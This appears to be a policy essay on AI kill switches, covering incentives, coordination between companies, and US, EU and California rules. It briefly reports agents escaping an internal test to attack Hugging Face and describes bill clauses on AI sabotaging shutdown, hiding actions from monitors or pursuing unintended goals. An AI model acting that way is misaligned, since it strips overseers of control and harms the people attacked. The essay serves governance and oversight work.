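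Both developers would gain from a rule that made them both pay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. But a company can have a selfish reason to ask for a costly rule if the rule also binds its rivals. It may also hope that the rule will burden smaller rivals more, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good.

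In this example, a penalty for skipping has to cost the developers more than 1 on average to change their choice. If the regulator catches only half of those who skip, the penalty has to exceed 2. The developers would also choose to pay, without a law, if the mechanism cost less than 1. Suppose shared research cut its price from 2 to 0.5. If B pays, A would get 9.5 by paying and 9 by skipping. If B skips, A would get 4.5 by paying and 4 by skipping.

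Customers could have a similar effect. A bank might prefer an agent that it can reliably stop, so the developer that paid would win business from the other. But the bank would need a way to check that the mechanism works as advertised, such as published results from independent tests.

A national rule changes the choice only for the companies it covers. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If developer B were in another country, a rule that bound only A would leave A with 3 and B with 9. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the safety tax, which is much smaller for the ability to cut off a model's users than for an agent that gives up half its output.

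### Incidents that involve several companies

An agent may belong to one company, run on a second company's servers, use a third company's model and attack a fourth. Feldgoise and colleagues write that if someone misuses a commercial model, blocking that person's network address or access to the model may be enough. They add that stopping an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer's knowledge may take broader cut-offs and more coordination among the people who control them.

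Companies can speed up that coordination by agreeing beforehand on whom to call, what proof of authority to accept, and how to confirm that a stop has worked. Ten companies would need 45 agreements if each pair made its own, but with a common format, each company would have to adopt only one.

Proof of authority also matters for the agents. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 obeyed shutdown requests far more reliably when it could check who had sent them. If every developer used its own kind of signature, a cloud company might be unable to show another company's agent that an order was genuine.

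A common format for requests to stop an agent need not give anybody new powers. The company receiving a request could still check the evidence first, or suspend the agent for an hour while it checks. The format would help most between companies that have never dealt with each other. It would not have been enough in July, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it, and OpenAI did not trace them to its own tests until four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Companies would also need a common way to identify agents.

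### The case against a common switch

If all developers use the same mechanism, they also share its flaws. For example, five developers might have separate designs that each fail independently 5% of the time, and could replace them with one shared design that fails 2% of the time.

| Arrangement | At least one developer's mechanism fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate designs | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
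| One shared design | 2% | 2% |

The shared design is much safer if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Separate designs are safer if people can survive one failure but not five at once, for example because the other companies' systems still work and can help contain the damage. The table makes separate designs look safer than they are, because developers copy one another and their failures are unlikely to be independent. On the other hand, an agent that discovered a flaw in the shared design could use it against any developer until somebody fixed it.

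Developers can share a design without sharing control of it. Five companies could run the same well-tested software with five separate keys, so that a thief who stole one key could stop only one company's systems. A single key for all five companies would be a far more attractive target. Because it would shut down every provider at once, a hospital that lost its usual model would also lose the most obvious fallback, which is moving to another provider.

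Whoever controls a shared kill switch could misuse it. Perez reports that when Anthropic contested the order to restrict Claude Fable 5, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. A switch that covered all developers would make it more important to get that process right.

Different uses also call for different ways of stopping. An immediate halt would suit a cybersecurity test on an isolated network but not an agent that is moving patient records. An orderly shutdown would suit that agent but not a hostile one. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise expect different types of incident to need different switches.

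These objections are strong against a single switch. They have much less force against a common duty to have one.

### What developers could share instead

Developers can share quite a lot without connecting their systems to the same switch.

| What they share | What it helps with | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Makes safer designs cheaper | Whether to use the results |
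| Tests | Reveals weak mechanisms and lets customers compare them | How to build the mechanism |
| A required result, such as ending all use of a model within ten minutes | Keeps companies from competing by leaving the mechanism out | How to achieve the result |
| Contacts and a format for stop requests | Speeds up the response when an incident involves several companies | How to respond to each request |
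| One switch | Stops many systems with one order | Very little |

If everyone uses the same published test cases, developers may fit their models to them, and a good score will then be weak evidence of how the models behave in new situations. Evaluators can share the test method and keep some of the cases private.

The industry's own proposals mostly concern research, evaluation and the pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to slow the automation of AI development. In his September essay, Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints for new capabilities and evaluators inside the companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Perez points out that these proposals leave open who may stop a system that is already running, and on what evidence. Jack Clark's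 suggestion of mandatory kill switches comes closer to addressing that question.

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus point to further research that developers could share on verifying emergency mechanisms and on AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Both are good subjects for shared work because a company that finds a blind spot in its monitor has probably found one in its competitors' monitors too. Publishing every detail could help an agent exploit the blind spot, so the companies may need to exchange some results privately first.

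### What the law already requires

Few laws require even the ability to stop an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when the system may start again.

The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act specifies the result but leaves the design to the developer, so it avoids most of the problems of a common switch. But Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system, when, how they should handle resistance, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A company could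 install a working button without making anyone responsible for pressing it. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization also provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services.

Congress has not passed any law on who has the power to stop an AI system, and according to Perez, state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of advanced models and agents but does not specify who may order a company to withdraw one. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

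The government has nevertheless held back models from two companies. It used export controls for Anthropic's. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which Perez traces to voluntary agreements. The two cases suggest that a determined government can stop a company's release without a dedicated law. But the government lacks a settled procedure for making that decision, hearing objections and letting the company resume.

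### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would supply part of that procedure. It would apply to a company that meets both of these tests:

- It operates, and offers to others, an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.
- It earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

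Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring a graduated response, which could include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving its users to a backup or earlier version. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, so companies might have to meet the rules three months before they see the standards.

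The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
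- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

This list would cover a system that hid its actions from a monitor, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. It would also cover an unintended goal, which is one kind of change in agency. To issue an emergency order, the department would need an imminent incident and would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. That consultation could take longer than an agent would take to do serious damage.

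A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

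The bill does fairly well on preserving evidence, one of the gaps listed in Perez's survey. It does not specify when a stopped system may run again, or how a developer, a cloud company and a customer should coordinate a stop.

The bill has two other weaknesses, both in the steps before the cut-off. It does not require companies to monitor their systems. They must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company that monitors less carefully will have fewer incidents to report. The bill itself also does not require regular tests of the shutdown capability. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of finding it, so a company could discover during an emergency that its switch was broken and still avoid a penalty by fixing it in that time.

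Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company earning $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so either maximum penalty would exceed its revenue. A company earning $20 billion would take in about $55 million a day and might profit by paying the fine for a while, though the department could make that riskier by asking the Attorney General to sue.

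The bill might also have missed the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might still have covered OpenAI, since it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing" or deal clearly with unreleased models. This gap is large because developers try their most capable systems internally before anyone else can use them.

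The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### Other proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The Secretary could act before an incident, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act applies only after one. The power would cover development as well as deployment, which makes it better suited to dangers that appear in internal tests. The bill would also have the government license independent organisations to assess companies' practices.

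As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California hopes to use those audits to check companies' switches. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective and override weaker ones, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no accompanying bill text. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum. Governments face the same question here as developers do, which is whether to share one solution. A uniform national rule is easier for companies to follow, while a federal minimum lets one state try a stricter rule before others adopt it.

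Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Its guidelines would help organisations track agents, verify who built them, monitor their behaviour and decide whether it is acceptable. A week later, WLRN listed it among bills that had not yet been formally introduced. Of the three, it comes closest to providing the shared formats and identifiers that an incident involving several companies would require.

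### California's order and recommendations

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave state officials until 16 November to report on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law. One would require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and have an independent organisation continually verify that it works. Another would add losses of control, like those developers had recently disclosed, to the incidents that companies must report.

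The order itself did not require any company to install a switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate stop. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the terms. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to comply until the court did. After each order, the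 state's emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

The evidence requirement could be hard to meet in time. OpenAI staff had evidence of agents reaching the internet in May and again in June, but did not recognise how serious it was. A state official would have depended on the company's account of that evidence. The recommendations would help by shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. But the agents took less than 24 hours to gain administrator access at Hugging Face.

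The developer would therefore keep the main responsibility, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. Al Bayan reports that companies would have to draw up containment plans with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These provisions cover coordination and resistance to shutdown, which the AI Kill Switch Act largely leaves out. According to the report, models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

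The plan relies heavily on the auditors who would run the tests. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The advisers suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. State assignment would remove the clearest conflict of interest, but auditors would still need the companies' cooperation to understand unfamiliar systems.

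None of this is binding yet. Legislators could propose bills to carry out the recommendations from 7 December. Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation, so a law passed quickly could require tests before the state had approved anyone to run them.
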